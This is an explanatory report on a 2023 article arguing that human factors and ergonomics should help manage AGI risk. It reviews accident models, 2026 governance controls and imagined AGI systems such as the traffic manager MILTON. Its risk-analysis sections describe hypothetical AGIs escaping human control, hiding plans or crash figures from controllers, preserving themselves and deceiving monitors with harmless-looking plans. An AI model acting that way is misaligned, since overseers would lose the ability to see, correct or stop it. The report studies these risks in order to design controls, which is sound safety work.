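# Salmon et al. (2023) on managing the risks of artificial general intelligence through human factors and ergonomics

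## What did the article argue, and where did it come from?

Human factors and ergonomics (HFE) studies how people interact with the other parts of a system and designs the system for safety and performance. Its practitioners work on systems such as aircraft, nuclear plants, hospitals and factories. In *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence*, Salmon, Baber and eight colleagues (2023) argued that HFE should also help to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. By AGI they mean AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, learn new ones and improve itself. They warned that such a system could threaten humanity's existence. Despite much talk of HFE's critical role in designing AGI, they saw little evidence that HFE was influencing the programs trying to build it.

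The authors are Paul Salmon, Peter Hancock, Tony Carden, Scott McLean, Gemma Read, Chris Baber, Neville Stanton, Catherine Burns, Nancy Cooke and Missy Cummings. Their peer-reviewed article went online on 28 May 2023 and appears in *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Manufacturing & Service Industries*, volume 33, issue 5, pages 366 to 378. Salmon, the lead author, is professor of human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) in Queensland, Australia. HFES Europe's undated profile, *Paul Salmon*, lists him as the journal's current editor in chief. The account of the argument here is based on the article's abstract and the same researchers' other papers.

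### The terms

*Core Competencies in Human Factors and Ergonomics (HFE)* (Graf, 2021) sets out what the International Ergonomics Association expects its professionals to know. Graf holds that they must pursue people's well-being and the performance of the whole system at the same time. The association used to describe physical, cognitive and organisational specialities. Graf rejects this division, arguing that someone who attends to only one of the three is not doing HFE at all. For example, an ergonomist who calculates a safe lifting limit has still done the job badly if supervisors do not back the limit or workers cannot understand the instructions.

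The argument draws on the idea of a sociotechnical system, in which people, organisations, technologies and procedures interact to produce an outcome. The term dates from the 1950s, when Eric Trist and Fred Emery of the Tavistock Institute in London studied how skill and teamwork affected output in coal mines. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* (Waterson, Robertson and colleagues, 2015), which Cooke and Stanton also co-wrote, recounts the history. The Tavistock researchers thought that organisations could choose how to fit people and tools to each other, and that good choices would improve productivity, job satisfaction and safety together. Safety researchers took up the idea later. After Chernobyl, the Zeebrugge ferry disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, they shifted their attention from individual error towards how organisations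 manage safety.

Salmon applies the same thinking to AI. In UniSC's February 2025 essay *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, he describes AI as one component among many, alongside humans, other technologies, data, organisations and procedures, and says safety depends on how they all interact. For example, a program that recommends drug doses can be accurate and still harm patients if the ward's routine leaves staff no time to catch its rare mistakes.

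The definition of AGI is less settled, even within this group. *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, the UniSC page for the group's research project, contrasts AGI with "narrow" AI that plays chess or drives a car. It also attributes "their own thoughts, worries, feelings" to future AGI systems, a much bigger claim that the safety argument does not depend on. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for any non-human agent with human-level intelligence or above, which includes superintelligence.

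The group's confidence that AGI will arrive has changed over time. The project page gives 2050 as the consensus date, and the 2023 abstract calls AGI the "next and forthcoming evolution" of AI. By 2025, Salmon was writing that it was not certain anyone would ever develop AGI, though he thought it likely to come sooner than people expect. He had also begun to put "narrow" in quotation marks when describing current AI.

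### Three questions and four activities

Salmon and his co-authors asked what risks AGI might bring, which HFE concepts its designers should consider, and what people working in HFE should do, given that the discipline covers so many areas that its role in AGI was unclear.

The ten contributors held diverse views on risk but broadly agreed that AGI "potentially poses an existential threat", meaning a threat to humanity's survival. The word "potentially" is loose enough that people who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two could both agree with the statement. The agreement shows that all ten take the possibility seriously, but it gives policymakers no way to rank AGI against other dangers.

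They also agreed that many HFE concepts should influence how people design and operate AGI. Two typical HFE concepts are situation awareness and workload. Graf's glossary explains situation awareness as how a person or group perceives a situation in real time, and how that perception changes and shapes decisions. Both concepts are clearly useful to anyone supervising a machine that works faster than they can follow, since a person who has lost track of what the system is doing is in no position to stop it.

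The answer to the third question was a range of activities, and the abstract names four.

One proposal is collaboration with AGI developers. This would directly address the absence of HFE from AGI development that the authors criticized, but HFE researchers cannot do it unless a company lets them in. McLean and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Seth Baum that identified 45 active AGI projects, most of which had no identifiable engagement with safety. If that was still roughly true in 2023, other safety disciplines were missing from AGI development too.

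Another recommendation is to publish HFE work in other relevant disciplines. Developers presumably do not read ergonomics journals, so an argument about AGI design published only there will reach people who already accept it. The 2023 article has this problem itself. McLean and colleagues did better in 2021 by publishing their review in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*.

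The authors also want HFE embedded throughout the AGI lifecycle, from the first conception of a system to its daily operation. Graf calls HFE most valuable when designers use it proactively. With any technology, a specialist who joins at the start can change what the operator has to do, rather than writing a training course or a warning after the design is finished. McLean and colleagues give a reason specific to AGI, which is that a system able to redesign itself may outgrow the controls its makers first put on it. A safety review done before launch would then be out of date within a year, so somebody would have to keep checking the system.

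The remaining activity is to apply systems HFE methods to identify and manage risks. These methods map how decisions, information and control pass between people, organisations and machines. Several of them, such as the risk management framework that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1997, cover company management and government as well as the workplace. Graf recommends a handful of the methods to every HFE professional. One of these, Net-HARMS, is used to look for "emergent" risks, which appear only when risks from different parts of a system combine. Of the activities the article lists, applying these methods is the most likely to produce findings about AGI. The others mostly concern bringing HFE people and their ideas into decision-making.

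### Ten researchers, ten authors

The article presents "the perspectives of 10 researchers working in AI safety", according to its abstract, and these appear to be its own ten authors. If so, it is a collection of expert opinion from within one discipline. It involved no sampling or experiment. Expert opinion is a respectable thing for a journal to publish, particularly on a technology that does not yet exist, but "broad agreement" among co-authors is weaker evidence than it would be among strangers.

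The co-authors' agreement means even less because many of them had worked together on AGI before, so disagreement would have been surprising. Seven of the ten, all but Burns, Cooke and Cummings, had already signed at least one of three earlier pieces on the subject. All three pieces treated human extinction as a real possibility.

For comparison, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The panel's mean estimate was a 21.5% chance (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities within five years if organisations and governments added no further AI-specific safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for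 example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

Saeri and colleagues stress that their numbers summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. A Delphi study is still opinion, then. But it is opinion with a number and a spread attached, from a much larger group, and a critic can see how much the experts disagreed. (Salmon is one of the study's listed authors, many of whom sat on the panel, so it is not wholly independent of the 2023 article either.)

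### The earlier work

The argument starts with *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, a short essay for general readers that Salmon, Hancock and Carden published on the website The Conversation in January 2019. They called the next decade or so a critical period. They expected the danger to come from competence, since an AGI could do harm without malice by reaching its stated goal in a way no human would have allowed. An AGI told to prevent HIV might kill everyone who carries the virus, and a military drone might destroy a community because that is the only way to be certain of hitting its target.

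Salmon et al. argue for acting early. They reason that many of the controls that keep people in check depend on consciousness, emotion and moral values, and that an AGI could do great harm without any of these, so society needs other controls. They group these by whether they act on the developers, the AGI itself or the world around it. They also argue that HFE already has ways to find and test controls before a system exists. An analyst can model the existing controls and how an AGI would probably behave within them, identify the risks, design new controls to address them, and run the model again to check whether the risks are gone.

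The second step seems the weakest. To model an AGI's likely behaviour, an analyst has to know or guess what it would do, but Salmon et al. warn that it will devise its own strategies and perhaps its own goals.

Two years later, the same three authors applied the discipline's methods to a fictional AGI in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2021). The AGI, Prometheus, comes from *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by MIT professor Max Tegmark. In the opening of the story, published in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, a group called the Omega Team pursues general AI inside a company that makes its money from narrow AI. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*, the team succeeds and uses Prometheus to build an entertainment empire, grow enormously rich and reshape world politics through the news media.

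The choice suits an HFE paper because much of the danger in the story comes from what a small group of people do with the machine. Salmon, Carden and Hancock identified fifteen categories of HFE method and considered how each could help design such a system. They concluded that all fifteen could contribute, although some methods would need extending.

Three researchers in human factors and ergonomics (HFE) assessed their own field's methods against a fictional system, relying more on judgement than on testing. No category of methods failed, though a sceptic would ask what would have counted as failure. The more useful finding is probably that some methods need extending, since HFE developed around machines whose makers decide what they are for.

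The third piece has the most explicit method. McLean and colleagues, including Salmon, Read, Baber and Stanton, set out to learn how much peer-reviewed research on AGI risk existed. On 26 August 2020 they searched three databases and found 136 records. Removing duplicates left 97. They discarded 80 after reading titles and abstracts and another six after reading the full text, then added five from the bibliographies of the articles they had kept, for a total of sixteen.

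Eight of the sixteen were philosophical discussions. Five used some form of modelling, two examined whether existing standards and laws could cope with AGI, and one was a survey of public perceptions. McLean and colleagues sorted the risks in these articles into six categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AGI removing itself from human control | Failures to contain the system during development, and loss of control afterwards |
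| Unsafe goals | Goals that people specify badly, and goals that the AGI develops as it improves itself |
| Development of unsafe AGI | A race to be first that leads to poor-quality or dangerous systems |
| Poor ethics, morals and values | An AGI with no human morals, with the wrong ones, or with no capacity for moral reasoning |
| Inadequate management | Risk-management and legal processes that are not up to the task |
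| Existential risks | Dangers to humanity as a whole, including mass suffering |

These overlap, and a single article could fall under several. "Existential risks" is also an odd item on the list, because it names an outcome that any of the other five could lead to, while most of the others name a cause.

Sixteen articles is a surprisingly small number, partly because of how McLean and colleagues searched. They accepted only English-language articles in peer-reviewed journals. They left out conference papers, books, reviews, editorials, reports from governments and institutes, and anything on arXiv, where computer scientists post papers before or instead of publishing them in journals. Much AI safety work appears in those places. They also left out articles that dealt only with algorithms, engineering or architecture, where one might expect to find designs for safer systems. Their search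 terms included "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" but not "alignment", the common term for the problem of giving AI the right goals.

The authors partly acknowledge this, noting that computer scientists routinely publish new research in conference proceedings. They defend the focus on journals by arguing that governments and advisory bodies rely on peer-reviewed work, so a small number of journal articles may lead policymakers to underrate the risk. This is a fair point about influence, but the count of sixteen still doesn't measure how much anyone knew about AGI risk in 2020.

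This objection applies less to another of the review's findings, that only three of the sixteen articles described what the AGI would do. One covered a dozen professions along with smart homes and autonomous vehicles, another a malicious AGI, and the third AGI in manufacturing, communication and technology. The other thirteen discussed AGI in general. For an HFE researcher that is a serious gap, because most formal methods of risk assessment need a description of the tasks and goals, and the more advanced ones also need a description of the surrounding system. Salmon and his colleagues set out to fill the gap themselves. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, by Salmon, McLean and colleagues, describes an AGI whose job is to control uncrewed combat aircraft.

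## How would a systems approach control the risks of AGI?

A systems approach treats safety as a matter of control, where a control is anything that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits, such as a valve, a checklist or a law. Legislators and company directors, as well as engineers, would therefore be responsible for controlling AGI. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how such people depend on one another.

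Rasmussen came to this view gradually. His group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing safety systems for hazardous industrial plants. Accident records led them to study the operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, then managers, and finally the safety laws that managers must follow. He drew the result as a diagram of six levels, with instructions passing down the levels and information passing back up.

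| Level | What goes down from it | What comes back up to it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews, accident analyses, public opinion |
| Regulators and industry associations | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company | Company policy | Operations reviews |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | Actions | Observations and data |
| The hazardous work | | |

People add detail at each level. Legislators weigh safety against goals such as employment and trade. Regulators turn the law into rules for particular kinds of workplace, and companies fit those rules to their own equipment. Everyone has to use judgement, so an operator may do something no legislator imagined.

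The information coming back up matters as much as the instructions going down, because without it nobody knows whether the instructions worked. Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." He wanted analysts to check whether each decision-maker has clear safety objectives, can find out what is happening, understands the hazard and is willing to spend money on controlling it.

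The levels also change at different speeds, with technology changing faster than management and management faster than the law. Rasmussen cites an estimate that regulators typically need six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules. US law dealt with this partly by giving employers a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, which left the details to companies. Governments usually demanded documentation as well, because officials still needed to know what the companies were doing.

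### The drift towards an accident

Rasmussen also explained how a well-protected system can become dangerous without anyone deciding to make it so. He pictured work as having three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload, and the limit of safe operation. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures push the work towards the limit of safety, and if nothing pushes back, it will probably cross that limit eventually.

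Extra layers of protection may not prevent this. When a system has several defences, breaking one usually has no visible effect, so people go on doing it. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business had made separate decisions about the ship's design, loads, passenger numbers, timetable and crew working patterns. They were trying to run their own parts efficiently, and none could see the combined effect of their decisions. Rasmussen thought that if an extra precaution had removed the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later.

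The same thing could happen at an AI company. A manager might cut a week from safety testing because a rival is about to release a model, and nothing goes wrong. The shorter test becomes normal, and the next manager under pressure cuts another week. Meanwhile, another team relaxes its monitoring because it assumes the testers will catch anything serious.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, since people tend to use them up. Safety campaigns help only while someone keeps up the pressure. He preferred to find the limit of safe operation, make it visible to the people doing the work, and give them a chance to learn to cope near it.

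This advice is hard to follow with AGI, because nobody knows where the limit is. Rasmussen separated hazards by how people can learn about them. Safety managers can count small workplace injuries and see whether the number falls, and aircraft designers learn a lot from each crash. The rarest and worst accidents, such as nuclear meltdowns, provide too few cases to learn from, so designers need reliable models that predict how an accident would unfold. AGI is like nuclear power in how severe an accident could be, but engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a future AGI. The framework helps an analyst work out who should be watching for danger, but someone else has to identify the warning signs.

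### Accidents in which nothing fails

In 2004 the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson extended Rasmussen's idea from organisations to the machinery itself in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens because the controls did not enforce a safety constraint, a condition that must always hold. A broken part is only one way this can happen.

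One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had instructions that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer did this when it detected low oil in a gearbox, but catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air. Every component had worked as specified, but the design lacked a constraint that cooling water must be flowing before any catalyst goes in.

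If the imagined AGI prevented HIV by killing everyone who carries the virus, that would be the same kind of accident, and more reliable hardware would not stop it.

Leveson, drawing on the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby, says that any controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of how the system behaves, and a way to find out what state the system is in. A human supervisor of an AGI could easily have the goal and perhaps an off switch. An accurate model is much harder to keep if the AGI can modify itself. Finding out its current state may be harder still, since the supervisor might depend on the AGI for much of that information.

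STAMP also covers more of a system's life than Rasmussen's diagram, which concentrates on operations. Leveson draws one chain of control for development and another for operation, with links between them. Designers have to tell operators how they assumed people would use the system, and operators have to report back when those assumptions are wrong.

STAMP is a theory of accidents, and engineers apply it before an accident happens by using a hazard analysis called STPA. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes STPA in four steps. First, the analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback they get. Third, they look for control actions that would be unsafe. Fourth, they look for the reasons someone might take those actions.

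For an AGI, the loss might be deaths and the hazard might be the system acting outside its permitted task. An unsafe control action would be a manager approving an update to the AGI without a new safety test. The manager might do so because the last test report looked good, without realising that the report was for an earlier version.

Something similar contributed to an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. Scientists had shown that a catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, a liquid used to warm up the reactor. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the test. People at Moerdijk still believed a runaway reaction was impossible, despite similar incidents at other Shell sites. Leveson found that the safety equipment had worked as designed, apart from the final collapse of the reactor and a connected vessel. Dutch inspectors,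 short of resources, mostly checked that the company had the right documented procedures and made only a few spot checks on whether staff followed them.

Limited evidence suggests that STPA is better than older methods. Leveson singles out a 2022 comparison at a fertiliser plant. Experts had applied HAZOP, a standard method that looks for deviations from a plant's intended operation, and produced 436 recommended actions, but they missed a valve requirement that contributed to a hydrogen fire after the plant opened. A separate team who knew nothing about the fire then applied STPA. Both teams found useful things, and the researchers thought the main difference was what HAZOP had overlooked. Leveson, who has an obvious interest in the result, says that very few scientific comparisons exist. A fertiliser plant is also much easier to describe than an AGI.

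Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, whereas most engineers define it by the probability and severity of failures. Her definition suits AGI because there are no AGI failure rates to work from, but it gives governments no number for comparing the risk of AGI with that of, say, a pandemic.

### Three classes of control

As in its 2019 essay, Salmon's group divides controls into those on developers, those on the AGI itself and those on the world around it. UniSC's project page gives common sense, morals, operating procedures and decision-making rules as examples of controls inside the AGI, and regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance and infrastructure as examples of controls in the wider system. The Australian Research Council funded the group for three years to design and test controls of all three types.

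The scheme resembles one in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), which surveyed proposals for preventing an AGI catastrophe and divided them into societal measures, external constraints and internal constraints. Societal measures include regulating research. External constraints include confining an AGI so that it cannot affect the outside world. Internal constraints are part of the AGI's own design, such as safe motivations. McLean and colleagues (2021) reviewed sixteen articles and found that the risks and controls in them fitted these categories.

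Both schemes have a category for controls inside the AGI, but their other categories match less closely. A law restricting AGI research is clearly a societal measure for Sotala and Yampolskiy, but Salmon's group could count it as a control on developers or as part of the wider system. Salmon's group would presumably put confinement in the wider system as infrastructure, alongside measures as different as codes of practice.

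The more important difference is which controls the two papers emphasise. For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured a mixture that included regulation, confinement and "oracle" AIs that only answer questions. For the long term, they thought the most promising ideas were value learning, in which an AGI works out what people care about, and AGIs with human-like designs. Both are internal controls. Salmon and his colleagues want internal controls too, but HFE offers little guidance on how to program morals into a machine. HFE researchers know much more about developers, operators and organisations.

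McLean and colleagues concluded that it may be necessary to combine all three kinds of constraint, because each has serious limitations. They found only one article out of sixteen that did so, a 2017 model in which Barrett and Baum traced possible routes to catastrophe and included review boards, containment and safe goals as ways to block them.

Salmon made a similar argument in 2025, in the essay on AI myths that UniSC republished. He called regulation crucial but only one part of a network of controls that also needs standards, training, security, performance measurement and ways to report and learn from incidents. He described the EU's AI Act as a step in the right direction that would need a huge amount of further work to function properly.

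He expects interactions within the system to matter more as AI agents begin to deal with each other. For example, one company's agent might buy up a medicine because its price is rising, while another's raises the price because demand is rising. Patients would then go without the medicine even if both agents were following their rules.

Salmon goes too far, though, when he says that people need to manage interactions "instead of" controlling individual components. Leveson is more careful, saying that her approach keeps the older concern with failing components and adds to it. This difference matters particularly for AGI, because if one component can outthink all the others, the people in charge need to control that component as well as its interactions with the others.

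### The controls of 2026, level by level

The controls that governments and companies had adopted by December 2026 are a convenient test of the framework. This report's placement of them within the framework is only an illustration and does not come from Rasmussen, Leveson or Salmon's group.

The EU AI Act is at the top, though an amendment has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). In the United States, the White House has an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which is nonbinding according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls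 were due by the end of January (Reuters, "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", December 2026). Board reviews also have January dates (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

| Level | Control in 2026 | Information it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Government | EU AI Act; White House accord | Incident reports, auditors' findings, public concern |
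| Regulators and associations | Minimum standards for internal controls | Evidence of whether companies meet them |
| Company | Safety rules on when to release a model; board reviews | Findings of the safety team and the auditors |
| Management | Internal safety teams; time and staff for testing | Test results and staff objections |
| Staff | Testing, monitoring and shutting down models | Records of what the models do |
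| The hazardous work | | |

On Rasmussen's levels, the AI Act and outside auditors have different jobs, which a plain list of controls would not show. The Act sets requirements for companies, and auditors find out what companies have done. Auditors therefore improve safety only if someone reads their findings and has the power to act on them. If they report only to the company that pays them, a regulator will know little more than that an audit took place.

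Even a good audit may not lead to any changes. Leveson writes that company audits had identified serious risks at the Texas City oil refinery before the explosion there in 2005, but managers had not acted on them. The refinery's culture also discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to management.

The levels also make the effect of the EU's delay clearer. The postponed duties cover AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment, so they are not mainly about AGI, but the delay illustrates the time lags that worried Rasmussen. Leveson points out that when technology is changing quickly, people at lower levels may have to add to or modify the controls set above them. Here, these would be the companies' own safety rules. Those rules matter most during the delay, but they are also the most likely to drift because commercial pressure is strongest at the companies.

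In October 2026, the US government's AI task force told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Rasmussen's diagram shows such reports passing upwards from companies to regulators. But a company can report only what it has noticed and is willing to call an incident.

Staff may notice trouble much sooner. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The article drew on more than two dozen sources. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

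In Rasmussen's terms, this information skipped several levels, going from staff to a journalist and then to the public, whose opinion reaches government at the top of the diagram. Leveson includes whistleblowers among the sources of feedback to regulators, so such leaks can be part of a working system. But they are unreliable, because they depend on someone taking a personal risk and officials cannot easily check what they read.

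The Axios report does not show that the companies' internal channels had failed. The sources knew about internal debates, so people were evidently discussing the problem at work. But it also matters whether the objections reached someone who could stop a release and whether that person had to answer them, and an outsider cannot tell either. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers raised concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in cold weather, and NASA launched anyway.

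The framework cannot rank the controls. In Rasmussen's diagram, an arrow for a law has the same weight as an arrow for a work report. Someone with money for either fifty more regulators or fifty more safety researchers inside the companies could use the diagram to see what each group would do and what information it would need, but not to decide which group to hire. That decision would require knowing how often each control fails and how much harm follows when it does. Decades of accident records provide such evidence in aviation, but there are no such records for AGI.

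## What did the methods find when applied to imagined AGI systems?

Because there are no AGI accidents to study, Salmon's group invented AGI systems and looked for ways they could go wrong. Researchers call such an invention an "envisioned world", a description of a future system detailed enough to analyse. The main examples are a system that runs a state's roads and an uncrewed combat aircraft.

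Designers face a similar problem when they build tools for jobs that will have changed by the time the tools arrive. Miller and Feigh (2019) met this problem while designing software to support decisions on future NASA missions. In *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, they repeat four warnings from David Woods and Sidney Dekker. The future could take many forms, and the version designers choose may contradict research on people and work. That version will also leave out much of what the job involves, and its advocates tend to be too sure that only the consequences they predicted will follow.

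Miller and Feigh recommend analysing the work before the technology. Most of the limits on today's work will probably still apply, so an analyst can describe those first and then ask what will change. Salmon's group partly took this approach for road transport, starting from a STAMP model of how Australia controls it now. The approach is less reliable for AGI than for most technologies because an AGI might remove some of the existing limits. For example, a traffic control room today can act only on what its staff have time to look at.

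### MILTON, an imagined traffic manager

McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, imagined an AGI that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. They named it MILTON, for Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network. The government owns it, and a team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it. Its goals are to make the roads safer and more efficient, reduce environmental harm and keep the system affordable. It controls autonomous vehicles, electronic signs and surveillance systems, but cyclists, pedestrians and people who still drive their own cars also use the roads.

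The researchers developed the idea in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which of today's road-management jobs an AGI could take over. In the other two, they described MILTON using Work Domain Analysis, a method that maps a system on five levels:

| Level | Example from a railway level crossing |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Let road users cross the line safely |
| Values and measures of progress | Number of collisions |
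| General functions | Keep road users and trains apart; alert road users to a train |
| What the objects do | Give a visible or audible warning |
| Physical objects | Flashing lights, bells, boom gates |

The functions and objects here come from *Pathways to Failure?* by Salmon, Lenne and colleagues. The entries in the top two rows are only illustrations. Each item helps to achieve the items it connects to on the level above, so an analyst can trace a failed function to its possible causes. If road users don't see the lights or hear the bells, nothing alerts them and a collision becomes likely. This happened at Kerang, Australia, in 2007, when a truck driver who was apparently unaware of an approaching train drove on and the collision killed 11 passengers.

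Six of the eight MILTON authors then met for two days to turn their description into three networks, using the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) method. The task network groups 37 sub-tasks under five broad tasks: operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AGI, managing the AGI and handling public relations. The social network contains 33 agents, including people, organisations and machines, such as cyclists, insurers, cameras and MILTON itself. The information network has 41 pieces of information, including traffic status, complaints and MILTON's "imagination", meaning its simulations of what it might do.

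Finally, four of the authors worked out what information would have to pass between each pair of linked tasks or agents. The other authors reviewed the results.

### How to break a link

EAST Broken Links extends EAST to find risks before an accident happens. Stanton and Harvey introduced it in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, on the premise that most accidents, if not all, involve some failure to communicate information. One of their examples is the Zeebrugge ferry, which left harbour because nobody on the bridge knew the state of the bow doors. The analyst takes each link in turn and asks what would happen if each piece of information it carries did not get through.

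Stanton and Harvey tried this on a Royal Navy exercise in which a Hawk jet flies low over the sea to imitate a missile attacking a ship. They broke 31 links and found 137 risks. The navy had raised the jet's minimum height to protect its pilots. This made the jet less like a missile that skims the waves, so the ship's crew got less realistic training and were in more danger in a real attack. An analyst who looked only at possible pilot errors could easily have missed this risk.

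The link from MILTON to its human controllers shows how the method works for AGI. McLean and colleagues decided that this link should carry MILTON's plans, among other information, and then considered what would happen if the plans did not arrive. The controllers would not know what MILTON was planning and could not compare it with what its makers had programmed it to do, so they could not maintain an appropriate level of control. The researchers recorded this as a risk that MILTON would remove itself from human control.

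Suppose MILTON decided to reduce road deaths by discouraging motorcycling, and planned to make motorcyclists wait longer at traffic lights. Controllers who could see the plan could forbid it. Otherwise they might have to work it out from complaints, which would be hard to distinguish from the usual complaints about traffic lights.

The analysis does not depend on why the link broke. McLean and colleagues allow that a data feed might have failed, or that MILTON might have hidden its plans to avoid losing some of its freedom. These causes need very different remedies, because a second data feed would solve the problem of a failed feed but would not stop MILTON from hiding its plans.

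### The 363 risks

The team found 363 risks in total, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. They then sorted the risks by the kind of harm:

| Kind of risk | Between tasks | Between agents | Total codings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
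| MILTON leaving human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON preserving itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The totals add up to 488 because one risk can have several codes. For example, if MILTON does not know the status of the connected vehicles, it cannot manage them safely or efficiently, so this risk counts under both headings.

Most of these risks have little to do with AGI, so 363 is not a count of new dangers from it. If information about congestion does not reach the people planning bus routes, the buses will be late whether traffic is managed by an AGI, an ordinary computer or people. The list could still help someone designing a traffic system. The risks of MILTON escaping control or preserving itself are much closer to what worries AI safety researchers, but they account for only 24 of the 488 codings.

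Public relations is the most surprising category, and McLean and colleagues say earlier research on AGI risk had not identified it. They argue that if the public hears too little about MILTON's performance, people may stop trusting it and the government may remove it. The task also connects to all four of the others, so problems with public relations could spread to them. In this imagined world, humans monitor only the management of the AGI, so MILTON would apparently handle much of its own publicity. That seems unwise, since the researchers also worry that it might hide rising crash or emissions figures to avoid punishment.

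They also coded the risks for their effect on learning. Without detailed crash data, MILTON could not learn about new causes of crashes, and its later decisions would be worse. This problem already exists on a smaller scale, because police often collect crash data for legal purposes and leave out details that would help prevent future crashes.

The main design proposal is to let controllers see what an AGI is aware of, including its data, simulations and plans. McLean and colleagues call this "explainable SA" (situation awareness) and treat it as a critical requirement. It goes further than asking the AGI to justify a decision afterwards, because controllers could step in before the AGI acted.

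Such a display would be very useful if it worked, but the study offers no way to build one or check its accuracy. An AGI could also mislead its controllers by showing them a harmless plan while following another. Even an accurate display might be hard to follow. McLean and colleagues, citing Salmon et al. (2023), warn that an AGI with many competing tasks might combine them in ways that make no sense to the people working with it.

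### The combat aircraft

In their 2022 conference paper *It's risk, Jim*, Salmon and colleagues studied the AGI-run combat aircraft with Work Domain Analysis-Broken Nodes. This extension of Work Domain Analysis uses the same five-level map, but the analyst looks for risks by imagining that individual items in it fail.

The approach suits questions about goals because the map has a level for values. An analyst could take a value such as avoiding civilian deaths and ask what the aircraft would do if it disregarded that value. One possible answer is the danger described in the group's 2019 essay, that a drone would destroy a community to be certain of hitting its target.

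Salmon and colleagues concluded that the most critical risks arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or became "super-intelligent" and people could no longer manage it, rather than when it performed poorly. *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) applied three methods to the same kind of aircraft system and reached the same conclusion. This offers some reassurance that the result does not depend on a single method, but mostly the same people did both studies, so it is not an independent replication.

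Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, combined Broken Nodes with EAST Broken Links and sorted the risks into five categories:

- Sub-optimal performance, in which the system does its job badly.
- Goal alignment, in which the AGI's goals conflict with what people want.
- Super-intelligence, in which the AGI becomes too capable for people to manage.
- Over-control, which could describe commanders who restrict the aircraft so tightly that it cannot do its job.
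- Enfeeblement, a term that usually means people losing skills or independence as they leave more to machines.

According to Salmon and colleagues, conventional safety management has never had to deal with goal alignment or super-intelligence risks. It has often dealt with equipment that works badly, and they think existing defence design processes can manage most of the performance risks. The other four risk categories need new controls on the developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system.

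This is more useful to a defence ministry than a long list of risks, because it separates what the ministry's engineers can already handle from what they cannot. Still, AI researchers had been discussing the two new categories for years, and the group's 2021 review had already listed unsafe goals and escape from human control. The aircraft studies mostly show that analysts can use HFE methods to identify these worries from a description of a particular system. They are weaker evidence that the worries are correct, since the analysts knew about the worries before they began.

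### How far to trust the results

Nobody outside the team validated the MILTON networks or the risks. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this but say no experts were available, because as far as they know nobody is developing an AGI to manage roads. This is only partly convincing, since traffic managers and police officers could have checked the parts of the network that already exist. Stanton and Harvey got an officer who knew the Hawk exercise to comment on their networks as they drew them.

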